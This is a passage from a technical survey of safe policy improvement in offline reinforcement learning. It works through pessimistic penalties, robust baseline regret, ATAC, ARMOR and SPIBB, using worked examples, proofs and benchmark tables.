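With several contexts, copying the most frequent action can fail even when C* is close to 1, because the log's few wrong actions may all fall in the same contexts and form the majority there. The loss can then stay at C* − 1 or more however long the log becomes. Pessimism works both where the best action dominates the log and where the log is mixed. In the first case, the best action's penalty is so much smaller than the other actions' penalties that the rule picks it whatever the reward gap, and in the second, the rule has enough rows to compare rewards.

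That argument does not fully carry over to sequential decisions. Comparing two actions then also involves the estimated values of the next states, so the best action may not be chosen even if it has far more rows in the data. For values of C* between the two ranges, the upper bound contains C* and the lower bound contains C* − 1. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that pessimistic value iteration is optimal for these values too, but they could confirm this only in a three-step example.

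### Four ways to penalise uncertainty

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) describes three simple ways to build pessimism into planning with a finite table of states and actions.

A *reward-adjusted model* changes only the rewards. It replaces each estimated reward R̂(s,a) by

R̂(s,a) − κ/√N(s,a),

where N(s,a) is the number of times the pair appears in the log, and then plans as usual. Any existing planner can do this. The drawback is that a misjudged transition can cost far more than a misjudged reward, up to 1/(1−γ) times as much, while κ is the same everywhere.

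*R-MIN* assigns the value R_min/(1−γ) to any state-action pair that appears at most N_∧ times in the data. This is the discounted total from receiving the lowest possible reward forever. The planner must impose this value in every iteration so that it also lowers the value of actions likely to lead to the rare pair. Pairs above the threshold get no penalty, so one extra row of data can change a pair's value from the worst possible to the unpenalized estimate.

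*Variance propagation*, in an algorithm called DUIPI, estimates how uncertain each Q-value is. It treats the equation for Q as a function of the estimated rewards, transition probabilities and next-step Q-values, and uses a first-order approximation to carry their variances through it. The policy then relies on

Q(s,a) − ξ √Var(Q(s,a)).

DUIPI adds variances along a path, while a reward-adjusted model adds penalties. For twenty independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 each, the total before discounting is 0.045 under DUIPI and 0.20 under the reward-adjusted model. DUIPI therefore penalizes long paths less, but it ignores correlations between Q-values and needs a normal approximation to interpret ξ as a confidence level. Scholl and colleagues also found that it could choose actions that never appeared in the log, so they had to forbid these explicitly.

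*Worst-case planning*, also called robust planning, keeps a set U(s,a) of plausible next-state distributions for each pair and computes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ min over P in U(s,a) of Σ P(s′)V(s′).

If U(s,a) contains every distribution within a total absolute difference e of the estimate, the worst case is the estimate with up to e/2 of the probability moved from the highest-value next states to the lowest-value one. The penalty is small when all the plausible next states have similar values, however few rows there are. If the sets contain the true distributions, the computed value is a lower bound on the policy's real value. The bound can be far below the real value because it assumes the worst distribution for every state-action pair at once.

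The shop's three offers show how much depends on the settings. Variance propagation here uses the sample variances.

| Method | Chooses C | Chooses B | Chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-adjusted model | κ below 0.95 | κ from 0.95 to 1.39 | κ above 1.39 |
| R-MIN | N_∧ below 10 | N_∧ from 10 to 89 | N_∧ from 90 to 899 |
| Variance propagation | ξ below 2.67 | ξ from 2.67 to 2.86 | ξ above 2.86 |

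Worst-case planning matches the first row if it lets each success rate fall by κ/√n, because a sale is worth 1 and a missed sale is worth 0. Hoeffding intervals for the three offers correspond to κ = 1.55, so the planner picks A. Variance propagation still picks C at ξ = 2.33, the usual setting for 99% confidence. Eight successes in ten give a small sample variance, and ten rows are too few for the normal approximation.

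Tuning on one problem may not help on another. The best κ that Scholl and colleagues found was 0.05 on one benchmark and 2 on the other. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), which concerns sequences of medical treatments, also found that, in a toy example, pessimistic value iteration was highly sensitive to the scale of its penalty.

### When the penalty drowns out the goal

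In a bandit, too large a penalty leads to the most frequent action. In a sequence, it can lead to a policy that never finishes its task. Suppose a robot can wait at its starting point, where the log has 10,000 rows for waiting, or take a ten-step route to a goal worth 1, where each step has only 25 rows. In a reward-adjusted model, waiting costs κ/100 per step and moving costs κ/5. With γ = 0.95, the estimated values are

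- waiting forever: −0.2κ
- taking the route: 0.63 − 1.61κ.

Above κ = 0.45, waiting looks better, so the robot stays where the data are plentiful and earns nothing, even though the goal may be reachable. Truncating the estimates at zero, as Jin, Yang and Wang do, doesn't fix this. At κ = 0.5, both options then have an estimated value of 0 at the start, so the robot has no reason to prefer the goal. Four times as many rows for every pair would halve the penalties and raise the break-even point to κ = 0.90.

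The bound on the loss still holds in such a case, but the penalties along the route are large, so the bound allows a large loss relative to any policy that takes the route.

### How close is this to the best possible?

Jin, Yang and Wang proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. For any method, there is a problem and a dataset on which the expected loss is at least a constant fraction of the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Their upper bound exceeds this lower bound by factors that depend on the horizon and the size of the problem.

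Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, closed the gap for finite discounted problems. Up to logarithms, their version of pessimistic value iteration comes within ε of the best policy once the log has

N ≈ SC* / ((1−γ)³ε²)

transitions. They also constructed problems on which every method fails with probability at least 1/8 if N is smaller than a constant times this number. The earlier analysis needed (1−γ)⁵ in place of (1−γ)³. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the required log thus grows by a factor of 1,000 instead of 100,000.

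Two changes produced the improvement, each saving a factor of 1/(1−γ). The algorithm reuses the whole log in every iteration. Its penalty also depends on the variance of the next state's estimated value:

b(s,a) ≈ √( c Var(V̂(s′)) / N(s,a) ) + c / ((1−γ)N(s,a)),

where c includes a logarithm. The variances at successive steps contribute to the variance of the total reward, so they cannot all be as large as the range of the values would allow. A Hoeffding penalty assumes the largest range at every step.

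The result holds for every ε, so the log doesn't have to reach a huge minimum size before the rate applies. The result also holds for logs far too small to estimate all the transition probabilities reliably. But the constants are loose. In the proof, a constant of about three million suffices, whereas the constant in the lower bound is about 1/25,000.

No later method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than constants and logarithms, so recent work has turned to easier instances and other objectives. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews a bound that adapts to the particular problem. Its main term adds up, over steps and pairs,

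d*(s,a) / √μ(s,a) × √Var( r + V*(s′) ),

where d* is the best policy's visit frequency and V* its value. Poor coverage does little harm where outcomes hardly vary, and in a fully deterministic problem this term disappears.

*Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) extends the approach to long-run average reward, where no discounting limits the horizon. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) studies an objective that also penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy. It shows that a pessimistic method reaches the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the regularisation parameter is at least 1.4 times the horizon. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) studies objectives that weigh risk recursively at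 each step. It needs a new proof because the existing ones rely on the total reward being a plain sum.

All the optimal methods for finite discounted problems first estimate a model. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether methods that don't estimate a model, such as Q-learning, can match them for logs of every size while still using less memory.

### What the guarantee gives relative to the baseline

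For safe policy improvement, the useful part of the theory is the freedom to choose the comparison policy. Setting π = π_b gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π̂) ≥ V(π_b) − ζ, where ζ = 2 Σ_h E_{π_b}[ Γ_h(s_h,a_h) ].

If the baseline produced the log, its coverage coefficient is 1, the lowest possible. The bound also holds for all comparison policies at once, so on the same event, the learned policy is certain to improve on the baseline if some comparison policy beats the baseline by more than twice that comparison policy's penalties.

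In the two-step example, ζ is about 0.12. The returned policy, "always catalogue", has an estimated value of 0.55, compared with the baseline's 0.531, but its guaranteed value is only 0.500. The policy probably improves on the baseline, though this is not guaranteed.

Longer horizons make ζ much larger. In the 5×5 grid of Laroche and colleagues, γ = 0.95 and the baseline is worth 0.4. If 10,000 logged transitions fall evenly on about 100 state-action pairs and δ = 0.05, a Hoeffding penalty for values between 0 and 1 is about 0.19 at each step. The discount weights sum to 20, and ζ is about 7.7, roughly nineteen times the baseline's value.

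As in the bandit case, part of this looseness comes from including uncertainty that the two policies share. If the algorithm returned the baseline itself, ζ would still be 0.12 in the shop and 7.7 on the grid.

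## Can pessimism be measured against the baseline itself?

The pessimistic rules described so far choose the policy with the best worst-case value. An alternative is to choose the policy with the best worst-case *gain* over the baseline. Let 𝓜 be the set of models that are plausible given the log, and V_M(π) the value of π if model M is true. The two objectives are

- worst-case value: max over π of min over M in 𝓜 of V_M(π)
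- worst-case gain: max over π of min over M in 𝓜 of V_M(π) − V_M(π_b).

In the second, the same model applies to both policies. A model in which offer A sells badly lowers the value of every policy that shows A, including the baseline, so uncertainty about A affects the comparison only to the extent that the two policies show A at different rates.

### What cancels in the shop's log

With one context, a model consists of a success rate rₐ for each action, and the gain is Σₐ (π(a) − π_b(a)) rₐ. In the worst case, the actions that π chooses more often than π_b have their lowest plausible rates, and those it chooses less often have their highest. The joint Hoeffding intervals from the 1,000 rows are 0.448 to 0.552 for A, 0.437 to 0.763 for B, and 0.311 to 1 for C.

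Consider the policy "always A". Its worst-case value is 0.448 and the baseline's best-case value is 0.575, so comparing them separately allows a loss of 0.127. But "always A" differs from the baseline only in moving 9% of visitors from B to A and 1% from C to A. Its worst-case gain is

0.09 × (0.448 − 0.763) + 0.01 × (0.448 − 1) = −0.034.

The separate comparison is almost four times as pessimistic because it assumes that A sells at 0.448 under the new policy and at 0.552 under the baseline.

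Moving visitors from one offer to another has a positive worst-case gain only if the new offer's lower limit exceeds the old offer's upper limit. None of the six possible moves meets this condition. The closest is from A to B, with a worst-case gain of 0.437 − 0.552 = −0.115 per visitor moved. The rule therefore returns the baseline, whereas maximising worst-case value returns "always A".

If the observed rates stayed the same as the log grew, we could use the intervals to certify moving A's visitors to C at about 3,250 rows and to B at about 4,600. C would need fewer rows because its larger apparent advantage outweighs its wider interval. Moving B's visitors to C would take about 10,600 rows. Between 3,250 and 10,600 rows, the best policy under this rule would show C to 91% of visitors and leave the other 9% with B. The paired test for "always B" needed only about 2,100 rows, but it used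 a normal approximation and covered a single policy chosen in advance.

### Robust baseline regret

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) applied this idea to Markov decision processes. In one of its examples, the baseline takes a slightly inferior action in a state whose transitions are known, then the best action in a state whose transitions are uncertain. Its return is +10 or −10, depending on the true model. The best policy differs only in the first state and returns 1 more under either model, so +11 or −9. A test that compares the best policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best return, +10, rejects the best policy even though its worst-case gain over the baseline is 1.

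Their method starts with an estimated model and a bound e(s,a) on the total absolute error in each pair's transition probabilities. The plausible set contains every model within these bounds. With S states, A actions and N(s,a) rows for each pair, the set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ if

e(s,a) = √( 2 ln(SA·2^S/δ) / N(s,a) ).

Such sets can be large. For 25 states, 4 actions, 100 rows per state-action pair and δ = 0.05, e is about 0.71, so up to 35% of the probability can move from some next states to others.

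The safety proof is short. The baseline is one of the policies the method may choose, and its gain over itself is zero in every model. The highest worst-case gain is therefore at least zero. If the plausible set contains the true model, the chosen policy's true gain is at least its worst-case gain, so

V(π̂) − V(π_b) ≥ min over M of [V_M(π̂) − V_M(π_b)] ≥ 0.

This is safe policy improvement with ζ = 0 for any amount of data. With too little data, the method may return the baseline.

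Petrik and colleagues also bound the loss relative to the best policy π*. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, then

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2γR_max/(1−γ)² × (ē(π*) + ē(π_b)),

where ē(π) is the average of e over the state-action pairs that π visits. The loss is also never more than the baseline's own loss. For a policy that is optimal in the estimated model, the corresponding bound contains the largest error anywhere in the table, including pairs that neither π* nor the baseline visits.

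The bound follows because π̂ has a worst-case gain at least as high as π*'s, and π*'s worst-case gain is below its true gain by at most the sum of the model errors for π* and the baseline. Adding the two errors leaves out any cancellation between them, so the bound does not show the method's main advantage. The same bound holds for a method that compares a policy's worst case with the baseline's best case, each computed separately, although that method can do worse by an arbitrarily large margin on some problems.

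### Why the exact problem is hard

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, but maximising the worst-case gain over the baseline can require randomisation. Suppose one new action gains 1 over the baseline in the first of two plausible models and nothing in the second, and another new action does the reverse. Either action alone has a guaranteed gain of zero, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

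Even for one given policy, finding the model that minimizes its gain over the baseline is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. When only the new policy's value matters, worst-case planning can treat each state-action pair separately. The gain, however, depends on how both policies perform under the same transitions, and a change that hurts the new policy may hurt the baseline more and so increase the gain. Petrik and colleagues prove the problem is NP-hard by encoding a logical formula in it, so that solving the problem determines whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula.

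The difficulty disappears if the transitions under the baseline are known exactly. The baseline's value is then the same in every plausible model, so maximising worst-case gain reduces to maximising worst-case value, which takes polynomial time. The approximate algorithm of Petrik and colleagues treats these transitions as known by setting e(s,a) to zero for the action the baseline takes in each state. It keeps the original error bounds for all other actions and solves the resulting problem. They argue that the baseline often generated the data, so its transitions are well estimated, and that errors in those transitions often affect both policies alike.

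A variant of the shop example shows the risk of this approximation. Suppose the existing rule always shows A, and the 1,000 rows come from an experiment with the same counts as before. The approximate algorithm treats A's rate as exactly 0.50, so it would accept B at about 2,660 rows instead of 4,600. With 2,660 rows, A's interval still extends 0.032 on either side of 0.50, so the "guaranteed" gain of zero could be a loss of 0.032. The safety proof no longer applies because the smaller set of models may exclude the true one.

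The approximate algorithm nevertheless did well in two simulated problems. The first was a 36-state grid representing customers' progress through a website and their satisfaction. The baseline was optimal for a simplified model that ignored satisfaction. Over 40 runs, the algorithm reliably found safe policies, and with few samples it improved on the baseline much more than methods that used worst-case values or reward penalties. The optimal policy in the estimated model could be much worse than the baseline. The data came from a uniformly random policy, so the result did not depend on the baseline having generated the log.

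The second problem was when to buy and sell energy with a battery. The battery's physics was known, so only the movements between ten price levels had to be estimated, rather than transitions for 1,000 state-action pairs. The approximate algorithm gave the best results at most sample sizes, but these were averages of only five runs, too few to reveal occasional failures.

### A game between a policy and a critic

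Listing plausible transition probabilities is impractical when there are too many states to count. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) replaces the set of models with a set of value functions. In its method, ATAC, the actor is the policy π, and the critic is a function f(s,a) that estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and then following π. The baseline is the behaviour policy μ.

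The policy's score is its average advantage over the logged actions, according to the critic:

L(π,f) = E_μ[ f(s,π) − f(s,a) ],

where f(s,π) is the average of f over the actions π would take in s. The critic is the function that minimises

L(π,f) + β E_μ[ ( f(s,a) − r(s,a) − γE[f(s′,π)] )² ].

The first term favours critics that make π look worse than μ. The squared term is the Bellman error, which measures how badly f fits the rewards and transitions in the data. A larger β makes the critic fit the data more closely, which makes the method less pessimistic. The method chooses the policy that maximises L, taking into account how the critic changes with the policy.

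This is safe partly because the baseline scores zero under every critic. The logged action is drawn from μ, so f(s,μ) and f(s,a) have the same average.

Second, no policy's score exceeds its true gain multiplied by 1 − γ. Let Q^π be the true value function of π and V^π(s) its average over π's actions. Under μ's discounted visits, the average of V^π(s) equals (1−γ)V(π) plus γ times the average of V^π at the next state. Subtracting the average of Q^π(s,a), which is the average reward plus that same future term, leaves

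L(π,Q^π) = (1−γ)(V(π) − V(μ)).

Q^π has no Bellman error. If it is among the functions available to the critic, the minimising critic f must satisfy

L(π,f) ≤ L(π,f) + β × (Bellman error of f) ≤ L(π,Q^π).

For every β ≥ 0, the baseline scores at least zero, so the best policy does too, and its true gain is therefore at least zero. At β = 0, the critic can ignore the rewards and give a low value to any action that π takes more often than μ, so the safest response is to imitate μ. Practitioners can therefore start safely at β = 0 and raise it from there.

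With finite data, the safety guarantee has a tolerance. For N rows, values of at most V_max, and a measure d of the complexity of the policy and critic classes, Cheng and colleagues bound the loss relative to μ by a constant times

V_max/(1−γ) × √(d/N) + βV_max² d/((1−γ)N),

plus an optimisation error. The tolerance shrinks to zero as the log grows, provided that β grows more slowly than N. The bound doesn't require an accurate critic, because the critic's errors on μ's state-action pairs cancel when μ is the comparison policy.

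The method can compete with the best policy that the data cover only if β is well chosen. The loss then shrinks as 1/N^(1/3). A version that strictly limits the Bellman error would achieve a rate of 1/√N, but it is less practical.

In the shop, where γ = 0, the game has a simple solution for β up to about 83:

π(a) = π_b(a) × [1 + β(r̂ₐ − 0.512)].

At β = 10, the policy shows A to 79% of visitors, B to 17% and C to 4%. Its estimated gain is 0.017, but the joint Hoeffding intervals allow a loss of 0.016. The exact worst-case rule would keep the baseline. ATAC departs from the baseline because it penalizes critics that fit the data poorly, with a weight set by β, instead of excluding those outside a confidence set. Its guarantee therefore needs the finite-sample tolerance.

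The safety result assumes that the critic class contains every candidate policy's value function, a condition called realisability, and that the policy class contains μ. It also assumes that the logged rows are independent draws from μ's discounted visit distribution. Competing with the best covered policy also requires completeness, which means that applying one step of the value equation to any critic in the class gives a function close to some member of the class. The optimiser must be a no-regret algorithm, meaning that its average shortfall against any fixed policy tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

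### The 2022 benchmark results

Cheng and colleagues implemented the game with neural networks and tested it on D4RL, a collection of simulated control tasks released in 2020. They also tested an "absolute" version, which minimises the policy's estimated value instead of its advantage over μ. The table gives final scores for a selection of the 24 datasets, scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Scores for both versions of ATAC are medians over ten runs. CQL is an earlier pessimistic method.

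| Dataset | Behaviour policy | ATAC | Absolute version | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 | 86.6 |
| Walker, medium replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 32.6 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 | 62.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 | 111.0 |
| Pen, expert | 105.7 | 136.2 | 97.7 | 107.0 |
| Pen, human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 | 37.5 |

ATAC's median score beat the behaviour policy's on all 12 locomotion datasets, while the absolute version's fell below it on three. In one hopper task, ATAC improved on the behaviour policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10, whereas the absolute version did so only over a narrow range. The researchers chose β for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator, so the main scores do not show what a user with only a log would obtain.

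ATAC did not match the behaviour policy on any of the eight datasets that contained human demonstrations or data from policies cloned from them. The other offline methods failed there too. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the people's actions depended on earlier events as well as the current state. If so, a policy class that uses only the current state cannot contain the behaviour policy, and the safety proof does not apply.

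### Improving on a policy that did not collect the data

ATAC compares the new policy with the one that produced the log. But a robotics team may have a good controller for one task and data from another. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARMOR, which allows an arbitrary baseline. ARMOR uses the objective of Petrik and colleagues, but with learned models in place of a table. Its plausible set contains every model whose fitting error on the log is within α of the smallest achievable error.

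If this set contains the true model and the policy class contains the baseline, the earlier proof applies unchanged, even if the log never covers the baseline's actions. *ARMOR* (2022), an earlier paper on the method, points out that this guarantee avoids the error of order 1/√N in ATAC's safety guarantee. Coverage still matters for competing with the best policy. The bound on how far the learned policy falls short of a comparison policy grows with the square roots of two coverage coefficients, one for the comparison policy and one for the baseline.

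Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells. The agent starts in the middle and gets a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1.0 at the right, but the log contains only moves to the left. A method that maximises worst-case value goes left, where the reward is known. If the baseline goes right, ARMOR also goes right, because some plausible models have a large reward there, and in those models any policy that goes left would do worse than the baseline.

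In the ARMOR experiments, the baseline imitated expert data, while ARMOR learned from 14 other datasets, most of them of lower quality. Its policy added a learned correction to the baseline's actions. ARMOR was no worse than the baseline on all 14 datasets and strictly better on five. A result counted as "no worse" if the confidence intervals overlapped, a lenient criterion that a method returning the baseline unchanged would also meet. The five clear improvements are better evidence that the method is useful.

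### The baseline determines the goal

A user cannot keep improving a policy by feeding ARMOR's output back in as the new baseline. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal in even one plausible model, no other policy has a positive worst-case gain over it. A bad baseline can also meet this condition. If the shop had already switched everyone to C, the rule would keep C after seeing the same 1,000 rows, because C's success rate could be as high as 1.

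A third objective is to minimise the largest possible regret, the loss relative to the best action in each model. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* gives a bandit example in which this objective and worst-case value lead to different choices. The shop's joint intervals give three different answers:

| Objective | Policy returned | Guarantee if the intervals hold |
|---|---|---|
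| Highest worst-case value | Always A | Value of at least 0.448 |
| Highest worst-case gain over the baseline | Baseline | No loss relative to the baseline |
| Smallest worst-case regret | B for 45%, C for 55% | At most 0.25 below the best action |

The policy with the smallest worst-case regret could be 0.17 worse than the baseline. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that these objectives serve different goals, so none is better in general. For an organisation that mainly wants to avoid losing what it already has, the relevant objective is the gain over the baseline.

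### What approximation does to the guarantee

The practical algorithms solve their worst-case problems only approximately, which weakens part of the safety argument. The baseline scores zero in ATAC even if the critic is poor, but another policy's score is a lower bound on its gain only if the search for an unfavourable critic or model succeeds. If the search stops early, a policy worse than the baseline can score above zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that ARMOR's safety property fails if this search is too weak.

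ATAC's neural version updates the critic 1,000 times faster than the policy to approximate a full response to each policy, but its optimiser has not been proven to be no-regret for neural networks. It also replaces the theoretical Bellman error with a mixture of two losses, because training with the conventional loss diverged in a test on a hopper dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) concludes that such updates break the theoretical guarantees for the absolute version, which uses the same training scheme.

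Good average benchmark scores do not show that a method is safe, because they can hide the occasional bad runs that a safety guarantee should prevent. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran ARMOR without adversarially training its model, which removes the guarantee, and it still performed surprisingly well. On one hopper dataset its average score fell only from 97 to 83, but the standard deviation across runs rose from 5 to 23.

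A held-out test, as in High Confidence Policy Improvement, can restore a guarantee for policies found this way.

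## When should the new policy copy the baseline?

Laroche and colleagues introduced Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB) in 2019. The method counts how often each state-action pair appears in the log. If a pair's count is too low, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. This avoids the search for a least favourable model that maximising worst-case gain requires.

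### Copy the rare actions and optimise the rest

The user supplies the log, the baseline's action probabilities and a count threshold N_∧. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Build the estimated model and mark every state-action pair with fewer than N_∧ rows as rare.
2. Starting from the baseline, compute Q(s,a) for the current policy in the estimated model.
3. In each state, give every rare action its baseline probability. Give all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest Q.
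4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy stops changing.

This is ordinary policy iteration with one constraint, and it takes hardly any more computing time. Laroche and colleagues prove that it converges to the best policy in the estimated model among those that copy the baseline on all rare pairs.

Their example of step 3 has one state and four actions:

| Action | Estimated Q | Baseline's probability | Data | New probability |
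|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | rare | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | well observed | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | well observed | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | rare | 0.2 |

Actions 2 and 3 had a combined probability of 0.7, and the new policy gives all of it to action 3. Actions 1 and 4 keep their baseline probabilities because the log has too little data on either, even though action 4 has the highest estimated Q and action 1 the lowest. The average Q rises from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0. An unconstrained planner would have put all the probability on action 4.

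In the shop's log, a threshold of 50 makes C rare, with its ten rows, and leaves A and B well observed. C stays at 0.01 and B receives the other 0.99, for an estimated value of 0.99 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.602. The threshold largely determines the answer:

| N_∧ | Policy returned | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | Always C | 0.800 |
| 11 to 90 | B for 99%, C for 1% | 0.602 |
| 91 or more | Baseline | 0.512 |

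With N_∧ = 50, the new policy moves 90% of visitors from A to B. The joint 95% Hoeffding intervals allow a loss of 0.115 for each visitor moved, so the certified lower bound on the overall change is 0.90 × (−0.115) ≈ −0.10. The worst-case-gain rule kept the baseline for this reason. SPIBB switches because it checks only that B has enough rows and doesn't test whether B's advantage could be due to chance. If B's true success rate were 0.45 and A's were 0.50, then with 90 rows for B and 900 for A, B would still have the higher observed mean in about 18% of logs. In those logs, SPIBB would switch to B and lower the success rate by 0.045. A threshold of 50 is therefore too low for a user who wants ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05.

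### The safety theorem

Let π̂ be the policy that SPIBB returns, and let V̂ denote value in the estimated model. If the baseline produced the log, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π̂) − V(π_b) ≥ [V̂(π̂) − V̂(π_b)] − (4V_max/(1−γ)) × √( (2/N_∧) ln(2SA·2^S/δ) ).

The bracket is the estimated gain. It cannot be negative, because the baseline is one of the policies that SPIBB may return and π̂ has the highest estimated value among them. The last term allows for error in the estimated model:

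- V_max is an upper limit on the absolute value of the total discounted reward.
- 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, the number of steps over which errors can build up.
- S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The factor SA is there because the bound must hold for every pair at once, and 2^S because each pair has a whole distribution over next states to estimate.
- N_∧ is the count threshold. Quadrupling it halves the error term.

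In the form V(π̂) ≥ V(π_b) − ζ, the tolerance ζ is the error term minus the estimated gain.

For the shop, with γ = 0, S = 1, A = 3, V_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, the error term is 1.87 and ζ is 1.78. This bound is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1. The direct calculation gave a possible loss of 0.10 from the same log. It used the actual counts of 900 and 90, whereas the theorem uses a count of 50 for every well-observed action.

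For a fixed V_max, the error term grows only in proportion to the horizon, an advantage over importance sampling on long sequences.

### Why the proof can ignore the rare pairs

The theorem has no term for the rare pairs, although the new policy still uses them and the estimated model may be badly wrong about them. With only one context, C's contribution cancels out of the difference between the two policies' values, because both show C to 1% of visitors.

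That cancellation can fail when a policy makes decisions in sequence. In the two-step version of the shop, the site first sends each visitor to either the offer page or a catalogue with an estimated value of 0.55. With N_∧ = 50, SPIBB estimates the offer page's value at 0.602 and sends everyone there. The page still shows C to 1% of its visitors, but the baseline sent half of all visitors to that page, so twice as many people now see C.

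The proof handles this by treating a well-observed action and any rare actions that follow it as a single decision. In the example, "send the visitor to the offer page" then leads to C 1% of the time. The log contains 1,000 examples of this decision, and in eight of them C led to a sale. C's own success rate has a standard error of about 0.13, but its contribution to the page's value, 0.008, has a standard error of only 0.003. The log therefore doesn't need many examples of each rare action, provided it has enough examples of the well-observed action before it and what followed.

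The rest of the argument has three steps.

*Concentration.* Each combined decision starts with a pair that has at least N_∧ rows. Let

ε = √( (2/N_∧) ln(2SA·2^S/δ) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated discounted distribution over the state where the next decision occurs is within L1 distance ε of the true one, and the estimated rewards are off by at most ε times the largest possible reward magnitude.

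*Simulation error.* At each decision, the reward error and the error in the expected future value together contribute at most 2εV_max. The discount weights sum to at most 1/(1−γ), so for every policy π that copies the baseline on rare pairs,

|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ 2εV_max/(1−γ).

Laroche and colleagues suspect that half this amount would be enough but have not proved it. The bound holds for all the permitted policies at once, so it remains valid for the one that looked best, and the method needs no held-out data.

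*Comparison.* Both π̂ and the baseline are permitted policies, so

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − 2εV_max/(1−γ) and V(π_b) ≤ V̂(π_b) + 2εV_max/(1−γ).

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives the theorem.

Because of the grouping of actions, the theorem requires that the new policy take rare actions at exactly the baseline's rate and that the baseline produced the log. Otherwise, the logged sequences of rare actions would not be samples of what the new policy will do.

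### A threshold in place of a demand on every pair

Basic RL, which plans in the estimated model without any constraint, can have a guarantee too. Building on the work of Petrik and colleagues, Laroche and colleagues show that its policy is safe with tolerance ζ if *every* state-action pair has at least

8V_max² ln(2SA·2^S/δ) / (ζ²(1−γ)²)

rows. The guarantee is then only as good as the least-observed pair in the table. If the baseline never takes some action in some state, the condition fails, however long the log is. In all the experiments of Laroche and colleagues, the largest error bound in the table was 2, the greatest total difference that two probability distributions can have, so this guarantee was empty.

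SPIBB applies the condition to each state-action pair separately. The new policy can change the probabilities of pairs whose counts meet the threshold N_∧, and it keeps the baseline's probabilities for the rest. The user sets N_∧, so the algorithm can run on any log, however low its smallest count. When the log has less data, fewer pairs meet the threshold and the policy stays closer to the baseline.

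*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) compares the two requirements. If the user ignores the estimated gain, which is unknown before the algorithm runs, the formula for SPIBB has 32 in place of 8. SPIBB then requires four times as many rows, but only for the pairs that the new policy may change. A user can also choose ζ and δ first and then calculate the threshold, as *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) does with a binary search.

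Laroche and colleagues also point out a weakness in the approximate algorithm of Petrik and colleagues, which treats the baseline's transitions as known. If the baseline gives every action some probability in every state, the algorithm becomes Basic RL. SPIBB searches a smaller set of policies for which safety is easy to establish, so it does not find the best policy that is safe in every plausible model either.

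### Allowing the new policy to drop rare actions

Laroche and colleagues also tested a looser variant, in which the new policy may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. In each state, the variant goes through the actions from highest Q to lowest. It gives each rare action its baseline probability until it reaches a well-observed action, which gets all the remaining probability.

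In the four-action example, action 4 comes first and keeps its probability of 0.2, action 3 takes the remaining 0.8, and action 1 drops to zero. The average Q is 3.2, compared with 3.0 under the original rule. In the shop, the two versions return the same policy at every threshold because the rare offers always look best. If C had sold twice in ten tries instead of eight times, the variant would have withdrawn it. When every action in a state is rare, the variant must copy the baseline because it can't raise any action's probability above its baseline value.

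The variant has no safety theorem. Once the new policy takes rare actions less often than the baseline did, the logged sequences no longer represent its behaviour. The variant also uses unreliable estimates, which the original rule avoids, to decide which actions to drop. Suppose a state appears 150 times in a log. One action has 50 rows, and its observed and true success rates are both 0.50. A hundred other actions have one row each and a true success rate of 0.60. The baseline takes all these actions in the same proportions as the log. With N_∧ = 50, the original rule returns the baseline. The variant drops the actions whose single trial failed, about 40 of them, and moves their combined probability of 0.27 to the well-observed action. The estimated value rises by 0.13, but the true value falls by about 0.03.

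In practice the variant usually did better than the original, and in most of Laroche and colleagues' tests it was also safer. Their explanation is that a reasonable baseline tends to choose better-than-average actions, so the actions it rarely takes are mostly poor, and removing them on weak evidence is usually right.

### The 2019 gridworld results

The main test used the 5×5 grid where the baseline is worth 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated a log, trained a policy with each method and computed its true value. They repeated this 100,000 times, with logs of between 10 and 10,000 trajectories. The 1%-CVaR is the average over the worst 1% of runs, so it summarises 1,000 runs for each method and log size.

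| Method | Setting | Mean | 1%-CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
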